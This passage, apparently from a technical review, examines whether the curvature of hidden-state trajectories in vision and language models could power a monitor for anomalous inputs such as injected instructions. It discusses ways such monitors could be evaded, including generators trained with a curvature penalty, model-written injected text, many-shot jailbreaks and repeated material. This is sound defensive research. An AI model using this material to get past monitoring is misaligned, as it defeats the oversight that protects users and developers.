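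Because the scans were too noisy to measure angles, Xu and colleagues estimated how strongly each region's activity at one moment resembled its activity at the moment before, using a first-order autoregressive model like the one described earlier. In their simulations, as in the earlier formula, a higher coefficient meant a straighter path. In both listeners the coefficient was significantly lower in the auditory cortex than in the other three regions. The pattern remained when they compared only voxels with similar noise levels. They infer that paths become straighter in higher regions.

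That inference depends heavily on the model. Before fitting it, they averaged all the voxels in a region (or in a noise group), which leaves a single time series instead of a path through a many-dimensional space. Averaging keeps the fluctuations that voxels share and cancels many of the others. A region with a slow shared signal and fast local ones could therefore have a coefficient near 1 even though its full path was jagged, like the mostly slow path in the earlier example. The scans do support the claim that higher regions change more slowly, which researchers had already found by other methods.

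Blood oxygen also responds over several seconds, during which a speaker says many words, so these scans couldn't follow a path from word to word. The listeners heard only a natural story, with no scrambled or otherwise unnatural speech as a counterpart to the fades, so the study can't show whether the brain treats natural language differently. The evidence for language, from two people and a stand-in for curvature, is more limited than the evidence for vision, which includes dozens of clips, matched artificial controls, human judgements and direct recordings from neurons.

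### Networks trained on images and video

Researchers can use artificial networks to test what kind of training produces straightening. The 2019 study ran its clips through AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and several later recognition networks, and all of them made the natural clips more curved than they were in pixel space. A much simpler model of the retina and V1 straightened the natural clips and bent the fades, so learning to recognise objects in still pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient for straightening.

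Networks can learn to straighten natural movies without being trained on video. Toosi and Issa (2022), in *Representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, trained ordinary image networks on still pictures to withstand noise in the input. After some forms of this training, the networks straightened natural movies about as much as primate V1 does. The networks that straightened more also predicted V1 recordings better.

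In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026; first version 2022) compared many published networks, paying particular attention to *adversarial training*. In this procedure, a network learns to correctly classify pictures that software has slightly altered to mislead it. Every adversarially trained recognition network they tested had a straighter output path than its ordinary counterpart, and most had a straighter path than the pixels. Networks built to resist other disturbances, such as image corruption or small shifts, did not show the same effect. One network with a front end modelled on V1 resists attacks better than a standard network, but the paths in its later layers were more curved than the path of the pixels. This suggests that the training matters more than the robustness it produces. Harrington and colleagues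 find it puzzling that such a biologically implausible procedure has this effect.

The task a network is trained on also affects curvature. In image segmentation, a network labels every pixel with the object it belongs to, and those labels change from frame to frame as things move. All 12 segmentation networks in the comparison made the path more bent, and adversarial training helped only slightly. PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, had an output path about as bent as its input. This is expected, because a perfect prediction of the video would have exactly the video's curvature. In a small test of the off-distribution idea within one network, PredNet straightened videos like those in its training data slightly more than other videos.

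A model that predicts its own internal states has more freedom than PredNet, since it can arrange those states to be easy to predict. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a robotics model that learns from images to predict how its internal description of a scene will change. It reports that on a block-pushing task, the paths of these descriptions became straighter during training, although the training objective did not reward this. They became straighter than those of a comparison model whose training explicitly rewards smoothness. Language models fall between these two cases. Their output has to match the actual next token, but nothing fixes the shape of the path in their middle layers, which may be why they straighten text there.

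The design of a video network also affects whether it straightens natural videos. *Straightening of Natural Visual Sequences in Video DNNs* (Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen, 2025) used 1,102 three-second clips to test 19 networks trained to name human actions. Thirteen were convolutional networks, which combine information from nearby points in space and, in most of these designs, time. The other six were transformers. Several convolutional networks straightened the clips in their late layers, but no transformer did so in any layer. A follow-up, *Straightening of natural videos through local temporal integration* (Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen, 2026), added untrained networks and found that the effect in convolutional networks results from training.

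The researchers also shuffled each network's internal states in time and measured the curvature again. Shuffling should make the path more jagged if neighbouring states resemble each other. In transformers whose attention spans the whole clip, the original order was no straighter than a shuffled one, so curvature could not detect even this change.

Transformers can straighten trajectories, since GPT-2 XL is a transformer and does so. The video transformers learned to name an action from a complete clip, whereas GPT-2 XL learned to predict each token from the tokens before it. Zonneveld and colleagues attribute the video transformers' lack of straightening to attention across the whole clip, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the attention pattern from that of the training task.

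In 2024, Niu, Savin and Simoncelli trained networks directly for straightness, using artificial image sequences that change smoothly. These networks withstood noise and adversarial changes better than networks trained to ignore random alterations of a picture. Together with the adversarial training results, this suggests that training for either straightness or robustness promotes the other, though the network with the V1 front end shows that robustness can exist without straight paths.

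The method needs only an extra term in the training objective. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) describes one such term for models like *LeWorldModel*:

$$L = \text{average of } (1 - \cos c_k)$$

The curvature penalty is zero for a straight path and grows as the path bends. Adding it during training reduced curvature and improved planning, most clearly on two of the tasks. A developer could help a curvature-based monitor by training the model to straighten normal inputs more, but low curvature may then reflect the penalty and be a weak sign of how predictable the input is to the model.

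### Detecting generated video

*AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening* (Internò, Geirhos and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest working precedent for a curvature monitor, a detector called ReStraV. It takes 24 frames from two seconds of video and passes each through DINOv2, an image network trained on unlabelled pictures, which produces 75,648 numbers per frame. Treating the frames as successive points on a path, ReStraV measures the angle at each corner and the length of each step. It reduces these measurements to 21 values, including the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of the angles and of the lengths. A small neural network trained on labelled examples then classifies the video as real or generated. The whole process takes about 48 milliseconds.

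Internò and colleagues used 50,000 real videos and 50,000 from five generators, half for training and half for testing. Generated videos had more curved paths on average, and mean curvature was by far the most useful of the 21 values. The AUROC was 0.986. ReStraV caught 94.1 per cent of generated videos and wrongly flagged 5.9 per cent of real ones. (The reported precision fits a test set with about five generated videos for each real one, although the paper describes the set as balanced. This affects the precision but not the two rates just given.)

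ReStraV scored lower on generators missing from its training data. When it was trained only on older generators, its accuracy was 80 per cent on videos from OpenAI's Sora. On videos from Google's Veo 3, its accuracy was 83 per cent and its AUROC was 0.87.

Another test used only curvature to identify generated videos. The researchers paired real videos of physical events with generated videos that started from the same frames, using 198 videos from each source, and guessed that the more curved video in each pair was the generated one. They were right for 97.5 per cent of pairs with the generator Pika, 94.9 per cent with Runway and 99.0 per cent with Sora. This is impressive because the paired videos share the same scene, objects and lighting, and the test involves no training on labelled videos. But the task is easier than monitoring because exactly one video in each pair is generated and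 the real one provides a comparison for the same scene. A monitor receives only one input and needs a threshold that works for every scene.

Detection depends heavily on the choice of encoder. Internò and colleagues measured the difference in mean curvature between generated and real videos in 14 networks. In DINOv2, generated videos were 45 degrees more curved. In models inspired by human vision, which straighten video the most overall, real videos were more curved. Across the 14 networks, the amount of straightening had almost no correlation with the ability to detect generated video (−0.13). A detector needs a network that straightens normal inputs more than anomalous ones, and a large average fall in curvature doesn't guarantee this.

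Whether generated videos have more or less curved paths than real ones may depend on the encoder. *EA-Swin* (2026) plots paths from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, and describes those of generated videos as smoother. That evidence is weak, because the plots reduce the paths to two dimensions by a method that distorts angles. *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) reports that DINOv2 itself produces highly jagged paths for natural videos. If so, ReStraV's success would depend on generated videos producing even more jagged ones.

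A re-test by Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Where the Real Clips Came From*, casts doubt on how much of ReStraV's performance comes from unnatural motion. It examined collections in which real and generated videos have different frame rates. ReStraV samples about 12 frames per second, so it must use some frames twice if a video has only 8. A repeated frame produces a step of length zero, which has no direction, so the angle there is an artefact of the software. In one collection, GenVidBench, the real videos run at 30 frames per second and most of the generated ones at 8 to 10, so only generated videos contain repeats. According to Cakiroglu and colleagues, Michels and colleagues had already found that a single feature for detecting repeated frames comes close to ReStraV's accuracy.

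They re-encoded every video in the same way, at 8 frames per second, and retrained a simple classifier on ReStraV's 21 values. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.60. The same values separated two collections of *real* videos with an AUROC of 0.59, so almost none of the remaining signal could clearly be attributed to generation. However, the re-encoding puts repeated frames into the real videos too, which could hide a genuine difference in curvature. On a second benchmark, ReStraV scored 0.67 on the original files and 0.78 after re-encoding. Some signal may therefore survive, but that benchmark has only one source of real videos, so the classifier might be recognising the source.

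Changing the frame rate also caused false alarms. When the threshold was set to flag 5 per cent of one collection's real videos, converting those videos to 8 frames per second raised the share flagged to 72 per cent. Choosing a new threshold on real videos from the collection being tested restored the intended false-positive rate, but ReStraV then caught fewer fakes, with the average across two benchmarks falling from 39 to 22 per cent. Results also vary with the generator. In a comparison of detectors, *ATSS* (2026) reports ReStraV scores from 41 to 100 on ten sets of generated videos, with a mean of 88.

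The matched pairs remain the best evidence that curvature itself carries information, because they hold the scene constant. But videos with the same opening frame can still differ in frame rate or compression, and the re-test gives a reason to check those too. Internò and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer could train a video generator to fool the detector. An obvious way to try would be to add a curvature penalty like the one used for planning.

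### From average selectivity to an alarm

None of the experiments on people and monkeys could have shown that the brain uses curvature to detect unusual input, because the subjects never saw the sequences whose curvature the researchers measured. The observers in 2019 judged triplets of still frames from a clip, and the macaques in the V1 experiments saw the frames in random order with blanks between them. In each case, the researchers assembled the paths afterwards from hundreds of trials. A sharp turn in such a path therefore reflects how the visual system encodes separate pictures.

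The same design prevents the measure from detecting some unnatural events. If each frame is encoded separately, a reversed clip passes through the same points in the opposite order, so the average angle is unchanged. Internò and colleagues note that this also holds for ReStraV, so a video of falling objects would measure as equally straight when played backwards. Language models differ because each hidden state depends on the tokens before it, so reversing a text changes the states themselves.

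To test whether the brain uses curvature to detect errors, an experiment would have to show continuous sequences, some of which break the laws of physics partway through, and check whether a neural response follows the increase in curvature on individual trials. Internò and colleagues suggest experiments with gravity-defying motion and leave open whether the brain uses the shape of the trajectory to monitor errors. In ReStraV, a classifier outside DINOv2 does the detection, and there is no evidence that DINOv2 itself uses the curvature. A monitor on a language model would work the same way, so the model itself wouldn't need to detect the curvature.

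## Measurements in trained language models

Hosseini and Fedorenko ran four experiments, mostly on GPT-2 XL, to test whether language models straighten the hidden-state trajectories of text. They used 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words from books, newspapers and websites. They kept to common vocabulary and removed abbreviations and capitalised words, so the sample is tidier than the text a deployed model receives. The paper gives most of its results as graphs, and values read from them are approximate.

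### The fall in curvature and the untrained control

The first experiment compared curvature across the layers of GPT-2 XL. In the graphs, average curvature falls by roughly 10 degrees between the first layer and the middle ones, but Hosseini and Fedorenko report a fall of about 8 degrees on their conference poster. Every sentence's trajectory was straighter in the middle layers than in the first. A second sample, taken from web pages and cut to the same lengths, gave a similar result.

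The same network with random weights showed no systematic change in curvature from layer to layer. Attention in an untrained model still blends each token's vector with those of earlier tokens, which might smooth the path even without training. The control shows that GPT-2 XL acquires its straightening during training. Hosseini and Fedorenko did not train a comparison model on a different task, so the result doesn't show that next-word prediction in particular is responsible.

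In the later layers, average curvature rises again. Some sentences stay about as straight as they were in the middle layers, while others return towards their first-layer values. Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest this happens because the model has to turn its internal representation back into words. In the fox sentence, the final hidden state at "quick" has to make "brown" likely, and the one at "brown" has to make "fox" likely. The path in the last layers therefore depends on the sequence of upcoming words, which need not be any smoother than the input sequence. Hosseini and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar late rise in Gemma 2, although neither paper tests it. A monitor that used only the last layer could miss much of the straightening.

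### How much ordinary sentences vary

Individual sentences vary widely around these averages. Judging by the scatter plots, their curvature runs from about 110 to 130 degrees in the first layer and from about 100 to 120 in layer 20. Nearly all the simulated random paths fell within a couple of degrees of 120, so most of the spread among real sentences must come from the sentences themselves. The spread is also larger than the average change in curvature across the layers. An ordinary English sentence can measure 118 degrees in layer 20, which is almost as curved as a random path.

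The experiment therefore supports the claim that, on average, trained models of this kind straighten the paths of ordinary text. It can't show that a bent path identifies an abnormal input, because all 8,408 sentences were normal and some of them had bent paths. Interpreting a reading of 118 degrees on a new input would also require knowing how often abnormal inputs produce such a reading.

### Model size, training and architecture

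For the second experiment, Hosseini and Fedorenko ran the sentences through five GPT-2 family models with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The fall in curvature grew roughly with the logarithm of model size.

They also trained four copies of a 12-layer GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. In the copy trained on 1 million words, curvature barely fell between the first layer and later ones. The fall was larger at 10 million words and larger again at 100 million, and the layer with the largest fall moved deeper into the network. At 1 billion words the fall was no larger, but absolute curvature was lower, so trajectories in the first layer must have become straighter too. A monitor would have to measure absolute curvature, rather than the fall between layers, to register this improvement.

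Hosseini and Fedorenko propose that larger and better-trained models predict better because their paths are straighter. The trends fit this idea but don't establish it, because size and training also change many other things about a model.

The trends also appear in Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measured the same angle in these models on Wikipedia passages. Between 14 million and 1 billion parameters, larger models had smoother paths. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers became smoother over 143,000 training steps, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. Because the passages had at least 30 tokens, a very long vector at the first token could have lowered the average angle by only about 1 degree, which makes this result less vulnerable to that artefact than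 the one from short sentences.

How curvature changes across layers depends on the architecture. Hosseini and Fedorenko found straightening in Pythia-1.4B, OPT-1.3B and the recurrent network RWKV, but only after training. In BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, curvature falls only in the later layers. Skean and colleagues report that Mamba, another alternative to the transformer, changes less from layer to layer than Pythia does on several measures, including curvature. A developer would have to establish the normal range of curvature separately for each model.

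Skean and colleagues also found that curvature is strongly associated with how useful a layer's hidden states are for other tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. This result compares layers within one model, averaged over many inputs, so it doesn't show which inputs are unusual. When they fed Pythia unnatural text, they measured the spread of its hidden states rather than their curvature. Random tokens increased the spread, mainly in the first few layers, while repeated tokens reduced it in the middle layers.

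All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and the Pythia size comparison stops at 1 billion parameters. Even Gemma-2-27B, which Hosseini and colleagues studied later, came out in 2024. Most of the measurements also come from models trained only to predict text, while commercial assistants are trained further to follow instructions. The trend with size suggests that current models straighten text more, but five small models are weak evidence about much larger ones.

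### Text that the model wrote itself

The third experiment compared human writing with the model's own. Hosseini and Fedorenko took 5,815 sentences of at least ten tokens, gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of each and had it add seven more, choosing the most probable token each time. They then compared the result with the first ten tokens of the human sentence. In their example, a person had written "He is a young pup and will learn over" and the model produced "He is a very good player, he is a".

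The model's continuations had straighter trajectories. The two average curvatures separated at around layer 7, and the gap was widest near layer 20. On the graph, both fall by about ten degrees or less, so the gap can only be a few degrees. The result also held for continuations of 14 tokens, and when the model instead generated text by searching for the most probable whole sequence or by drawing at random from the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

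Hosseini and Fedorenko call this perhaps the most direct test of their hypothesis, since a model that uses straight paths to predict should also produce them when it generates text. But all three generation methods favour probable words, so the generated text is more predictable than human text. Any link between predictability and straightness would then produce the same result, whatever the reason for the link.

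Given this finding, a monitor that treats high curvature as suspicious would tend to rate the model's own text as safer than text written by a person. If an attacker used a similar model to write an instruction and planted it in an email, the instruction might follow a straighter path than the human writing around it. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the only model-written text GPT-2 XL read was its own.

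In *Latent Trajectory Discrimination for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2026) similarly expect human documents to change direction more than generated ones, because people revise, digress and shift perspective. Their detector cuts a document into overlapping windows, encodes each with a separate language model and learns from the differences between successive windows. It outperformed the detectors they compared it with on three benchmarks. The parallel with token-level curvature is loose, because each point in the trajectory represents a whole passage instead of a token. The detector also learns from labelled examples which differences matter, so its success needn't come from curvature.

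### Curvature and surprisal

In the fourth experiment, Hosseini and Fedorenko asked whether sentences with unexpected words have more curved paths. They estimated each word's surprisal from how often it follows the two words before it in a very large collection of web text:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_n) = -\log_2 P(w_n \mid w_{n-2}, w_{n-1})$$

A word that follows a given pair of words one time in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisal was averaged over each sentence and correlated with the sentence's average curvature, separately at every layer.

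In the untrained model, the correlation between curvature and surprisal was about zero at every layer except the first. In the trained model, it rose through the early layers and peaked near layer 20, at about 0.2 at most, judging from the graph. Curvature also correlated with surprisal calculated from grammatical structure, and correlated more weakly with word frequency. This suggests that curvature reflects how words fit their context as well as how rare they are.

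With a correlation of 0.2, surprisal accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in curvature between sentences. The correlation may be weak partly because the surprisal measure uses only the previous two words as context, while GPT-2 XL uses the whole sentence. Hosseini and Fedorenko also don't report a correction for sentence length, which affects the average angle when the first token has a very long vector.

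For single words the link can be weaker still. Barenholtz compared surprisal with linear extrapolation error (how far a hidden state lands from the predicted point) over about 10,000 words of stories in the smallest GPT-2, and found a correlation of 0.044. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.2 for whole sentences, because extrapolation error depends on distances as well as angles. The error still helps to predict how long people take to read each word. Compared with words low on both measures, words high only in extrapolation error took about 0.8 per cent longer to read, and words high only in surprisal took about 4 per cent longer. King and colleagues did find a link between curvature and next-token entropy at single tokens.

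Surprisal and curvature also follow different patterns around sentence boundaries. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) ran stories through Qwen3-4B and measured how much the path of last-layer hidden states bent from word to word. The path bent more just before a sentence ended, was straightest on the final word, and then became more curved again. Surprisal was highest just after the boundary. Ordinary punctuated prose therefore produces regular rises and falls in curvature.

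Part of this pattern may arise because He and colleagues averaged the hidden state of each final word with that of its full stop. If the two states are unrelated, the squared distance of their average from the common mean is half that of an ordinary state. On a path of otherwise unrelated points, the cosine at the final word is then $-0.5/1.5$, which gives an angle of 109 degrees instead of 120. At the words on either side, the cosine is $-1/\sqrt{2 \times 1.5}$ and the angle is 125 degrees. Averaging alone could produce a dip at the final word with higher values around it. In a monitor that converts tokens to words this way, a difference in punctuation could look like a difference in the model's processing.

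### Why training might straighten the path

Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest two explanations for straightening. The first is that a model learning to predict the next word also learns to predict its own next hidden state, which directly favours straight paths. The second is that the model carries forward slowly changing context, which smooths the path as a side effect.

Hosseini and Fedorenko proposed a test with artificial training data that would separate the two explanations, but left it for future work. In one artificial language, each word might depend only on the previous word, while in another, words might depend on a hidden topic that lasts for twenty words. Straightening in both languages would favour the first explanation, and straightening only in the second language would favour slow context.

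The existing evidence somewhat favours the slow-context explanation. At angles near 110 degrees, the path as a whole is poorly suited to linear extrapolation. Hosseini and Fedorenko also disabled parts of GPT-2 XL one layer at a time. Disabling attention in an early layer reduced the straightening, but disabling a feed-forward network did not. Only attention moves information between tokens, so we would expect this result if straightening comes from context that neighbouring tokens share. The result doesn't rule out the first explanation, because a model would also need attention to extrapolate from earlier states.

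Lubana and colleagues studied slow information more directly, in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and a Llama model. They trained a small network to split each hidden state into a predictable part and a novel part. The predictable part is a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens, and the novel part is a sparse description of the rest. To see which part carries slow information, they split the hidden states' changes over time into slow and fast fluctuations with equal energy, then compared each part with both using a similarity score from 0 to 1.

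| Part of the hidden state | Share of length (web text) | Variance explained (web text) | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 80% | 17% | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 20% | 66% | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The first two columns help explain why the measured paths are only slightly straighter than chance. The predictable part makes up most of a hidden state's length but little of its variation. Much of it therefore cancels when one state is subtracted from the next, so the angles mainly reflect the fast-changing, novel part.

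Lubana and colleagues also describe the predictable part's path as smooth. For one conversation, they report a tortuosity of about 2 for the predictable part and 25 to 30 for the novel part, where lower values mean a straighter path. These values come from a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, made by a method that keeps similar points together but doesn't preserve angles.

The method itself also produces some of the smoothness, because the predictable part is a mixture of earlier states, and neighbouring tokens have nearly the same earlier states. This effect can be strong. In a running average over the last ten points of a sequence of independent random points, each step adds one new point and drops an old one. The next step involves two different points, so successive steps are unrelated and the angle between them is about 90 degrees, well below the 110 degrees of GPT-2 XL's middle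 layers. A smooth predictable part is therefore weak evidence that training straightens trajectories. The same objection applies to the similarity to slow changes, because averaging removes fast fluctuations.

When Lubana and colleagues trained the same method on hidden states from about 81 per cent of the way through the Llama model's layers, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that late layers discard context that doesn't help to choose the next word. If slowly changing context straightens the trajectory, losing it would also explain the rise in curvature that Hosseini and Fedorenko saw in the late layers of GPT-2 XL.

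The meaning of an alarm depends on which explanation is correct. If models predict by extending a line, a sharp turn is almost direct evidence that a prediction failed. If straightening comes from context that changes slowly, a sharp turn means that features of the context changed quickly. Harmless text could cause such a turn, for example in a list of unrelated items or a rapid exchange between two speakers, and an injected instruction might not cause one if it stays on the subject of the surrounding email.

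## How the structure of a context changes curvature

Hosseini and colleagues compared natural text with shuffled text in Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 46 layers. They used 600 passages from LAMBADA, a collection of story excerpts whose final word can be guessed from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. The control was the same passages with their tokens in random order. The trajectories of the natural passages straightened from the early layers onwards, were straightest in layers 15 to 25, and curved more again towards the output. The trajectories of the shuffled passages straightened less.

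This result supports the claim that models straighten unnatural context less. Since the shuffled passages contain the same tokens, the difference must come from word order. But the result appears only as a graph of averages, without an effect size, so it doesn't show how many shuffled passages would be mistaken for normal ones. Shuffling also breaks nearly every relation between neighbouring words, which a gibberish jailbreak might do but an injected sentence of ordinary English would not. A monitor hardly needs curvature to catch shuffled text, because the model already assigns low probabilities to its words.

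### An arbitrary grid of words

A context can be unlike ordinary text and still follow rules. Hosseini and colleagues built such contexts from a task introduced by Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025). They placed 36 common words at random on a 6 by 6 grid, so "bird" might sit beside "milk" and "opera". A random walk moves from each word to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and the model reads only the list of words visited. The list looks meaningless, but a reader who saw enough of it could work out which words can follow which.

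They then inserted five-word test walks that were valid on the grid, but no run of four words from these walks had appeared in the context. Some test walks came within the first 64 tokens and others at the end of a 1,024-token context. In the early walks, the model gave the current word's neighbours about the same logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) as the other words, but in the late walks it gave the neighbours much higher logits. The late walks also had straighter paths in the middle layers (the $d$ of 0.75 mentioned earlier, from 200 walks in each condition). A very long vector at the first token can't explain the difference in straightness, because the measurement covers only the test walk and the two words before it.

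Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, average straightening had a correlation of 0.87 with the gap in logits between neighbours and other words, and 0.99 with the neighbours' logits alone. But each correlation is calculated from only five averages, and any two quantities that grow steadily with context length would correlate strongly. The correlations don't show that the model predicts individual walks better when they are straighter. The experiment also lacks a control with the same 36 words in random order, so the length of the context or the repetition of words may cause some of the straightening.

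In a harder version of the task, each position on a hidden 4 by 4 grid stands for a category, such as animals or food, and the model sees one of four words from that category, chosen at random at each step. Contexts run to 2,048 tokens. Straightening again increased between early and late test walks ($d = 1.16$). Hosseini and colleagues also kept certain word pairs out of the context. For example, "dog" might never follow "rain", although it follows other nature words and other animals follow "rain". When a test walk contained a withheld pair, the model still favoured the right words, though less strongly than for pairs it had seen, and the path was straighter than in a short context ($d = 0.6$).

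Curvature therefore seems to depend on what the model has learned from the context as well as from training. If a user pastes in a long file in a private notation, the opening might look abnormal and the rest increasingly normal. The same adaptation could hide jailbreaks that fill a prompt with dozens of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Because the exchanges share a format, the path might straighten as the attack proceeds, although these experiments didn't test such prompts.

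### Copying or learning the grid

Hosseini and colleagues argue that the model does more than copy. In a third condition, the late test walk had also appeared once near the start of the context, and this made almost no difference to the logits ($d = 0.10$) or the straightening ($d = 0.007$). This result rules out copying the walk as a whole, but it is a weak test of copying word pairs. A 6 by 6 grid has 60 links between neighbours, and a walk can cross each link in either direction, so there are 120 possible pairs. Each pair appears eight or nine times on average in a context of 1,024 tokens, so one more occurrence should change little even for a model that only copies pairs.

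Copying pairs may account for most of Llama-3.1-8B's performance on this task, as Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head, which are units that work in parallel within an attention layer. *Previous-token heads* add information about the preceding token to each token's hidden state. *Induction heads* use that information to find what followed the current word earlier, and the model predicts that the same word will follow again. With no heads disabled, the model gives valid next words a total probability of about 0.90. Disabling the top 32 induction heads reduced this to about 0.40, and disabling the top 32 previous-token heads reduced it to about 0.30. Disabling 32 other heads chosen at random reduced it only to about 0.85.

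Arditi also studied how the words' average hidden states come to form a grid. The grid still appeared without the induction heads but not without the previous-token heads, which suggests that it is a by-product of mixing each word with the one before it.

Such mixing would also lower curvature. Suppose each hidden state is an independent vector plus half of the previous token's vector. Neighbouring states then have a correlation of 0.4 and states two tokens apart have none, so the angle is about 100 degrees instead of 120. But constant mixing can't be the full explanation, because previous-token heads work from the start of a text and the path keeps straightening as the context grows. Arditi leaves open a similar question about why the grid layout appears so late.

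Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found signs of both copying and learning in the same Llama model. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found that the hidden states represented the two layouts in separate sets of directions. In late layers, moving the last token's hidden state from a prompt based on one layout into a prompt based on the other raised the scores of valid next words, even for pairs that the receiving prompt had never contained. The withheld pairs in the hidden grid also suggest more than literal copying, but that test is made easier because the model already represents words such as "dog" and "horse" similarly, and what follows one is a good guide to what follows the other.

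If copying is enough to straighten a path, an attacker might be able to lower a passage's curvature just by repeating material.

### Questions, templates and answers

In other tasks, the path doesn't straighten even though the model performs well. A *few-shot prompt* gives a model some worked examples and then a new case to complete. An example might give "Latvia" after "Q:" and "Riga" after "A:", and the model has to infer that it should name capitals. Hosseini and colleagues used eight examples followed by a test case, and analysed only prompts that the model completed correctly. They measured straightening separately for the question, the answer and the template between them (a line break and "A:").

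They also tested riddles with five answer options, comparing riddles on their own with riddles that followed eight solved ones.

| Part of the example | Countries and capitals, as examples accumulate | Riddles, after eight solved ones |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Less straight after the first example ($d = 2.18$), then steady | No significant change ($d = 0.18$) |
| Template or answer options | Steadily straighter | Straighter ($d = 1.8$) |
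| Answer | No significant change | Less straight ($d = 1.0$) |

Other few-shot tasks, such as counting the colours in a list that also contains animals, gave broadly similar results. In the task of picking the last of five words, straightening in the template and the answer shifted at first and then recovered.

The drop of 2.18 is the largest change in straightening that Hosseini and colleagues quantify, and it comes from adding an ordinary second question. It may be partly an artefact. If Gemma 2 gives the first token of a prompt a very long vector, a first question as short as "Q: Latvia" would look unusually straight and all later ones ordinary, which matches the single drop after the first example. Riddles have longer questions and show hardly any drop, which also fits this explanation, but the drop does occur in tasks whose questions are lists of several words. Leaving out the first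 token would settle the matter, but Hosseini and colleagues don't report doing so.

The riddle answers are better evidence that a legitimate context can bend the path, because they come well after the start of the prompt. They also show that familiar formatting doesn't always straighten it, since an answer such as "Answer: (E)" is mostly template, yet its path became more bent after eight examples of the same format. The paper doesn't say whether this analysis was limited to correct answers, as the few-shot analysis was, so some of the bending could accompany mistakes.

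Predictability explains only part of the table. After one example, the model can guess that a line break and "A:" will follow the next country, but it can't guess the country. That fits the straighter template and perhaps the more bent questions. But a model that knows the capital of Latvia can predict "Riga", and the answer's path still doesn't straighten. (A capital's name may be only one or two tokens long and an angle needs three, so this measurement must also depend on the tokens around it.)

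Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for different tasks. On their account, paths are straight when the model continues a sequence, but the step from question to answer depends on something that curvature doesn't measure. Their evidence is correlational, since they didn't alter the geometry to see whether the predictions changed, and it comes from a single model family.

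*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which supplied several of the few-shot tasks, provides some independent support for this account. Li and colleagues copied hidden states from few-shot prompts into prompts without examples, mainly in Gemma 3 models. On most of the simple tasks, the state at the colon just before the answer was enough to make the model perform the task. States at most other formatting tokens were not, although a probe could identify the task from them. The model seems to form a usable representation of the task at one point rather than gradually along the path. In the Gemma 2 experiments, that colon is part of the template, whose trajectory straightens. If Gemma 2 works the same way, the point where the model prepares its answer doesn't appear as a bend.

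A curvature monitor could therefore flag the answers in a harmless quiz but not an arbitrary list of words. Averaging curvature over the whole prompt wouldn't solve this, because a straighter template could cancel out a more curved answer. A developer whose service always uses the same template could measure the normal range of curvature for each part of it. This would be much harder for the developer of a general assistant, whose users choose their own formats.

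### Models trained to chat

Hosseini and colleagues chose the base version of Gemma 2, which was trained only to predict text, to avoid the effects of later training. (A supplementary figure's caption names the instruction-tuned version, but that figure shows the grid's layout, not its curvature.) A deployed assistant, by contrast, reads conversations in which special tokens separate the user's messages from its own replies.

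Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) ran the grid task in this format, though without measuring curvature, in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They gave grid walks to four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The hidden states came to reflect the grid about equally well in both places, but the models reliably predicted a valid next word only when the walk was in their own reply, where they could continue it directly. If curvature adapts in the same way as this representation of the grid, the hidden states could follow a straight path through a user's message even though the model fails to use what it has learned from it. In the base model, by contrast, straightness and good prediction rose together.

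Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured token trajectories in instruction-tuned models while the models were writing. They used 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic to compare these models with versions trained to reason at length. They recorded the hidden state at five layers for every tenth token. Their main measure was *directness*, the straight-line distance between the ends of the path divided by the path's length. They also measured how much Menger curvature varied along the path, which is different from average curvature.

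Harder problems generally went with more direct paths once Gjølbye and colleagues had removed the effect of length. Before that correction, harder problems appeared to produce less direct paths, but they also produced longer answers, and length alone makes a path less direct. On a random walk of $n$ equal steps, directness is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it falls from 0.1 at 100 steps to 0.05 at 400. In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the others. The mean angle doesn't depend on length in the same built-in way, but the difference between the two groups suggests that even two versions of one model may need separate normal ranges.

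Two other studies of chat models use units larger than tokens. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) changed models' behaviour by adding small learned adjustments to their attention weights, then followed the hidden states from sentence to sentence. In their examples, the path moved to a different region but partly kept its curvature, so a change in behaviour need not alter the path's shape much. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) measures how a conversation's trajectory bends, but defines "temporal curvature" as the cosine between successive steps, so a high value means a straight path.

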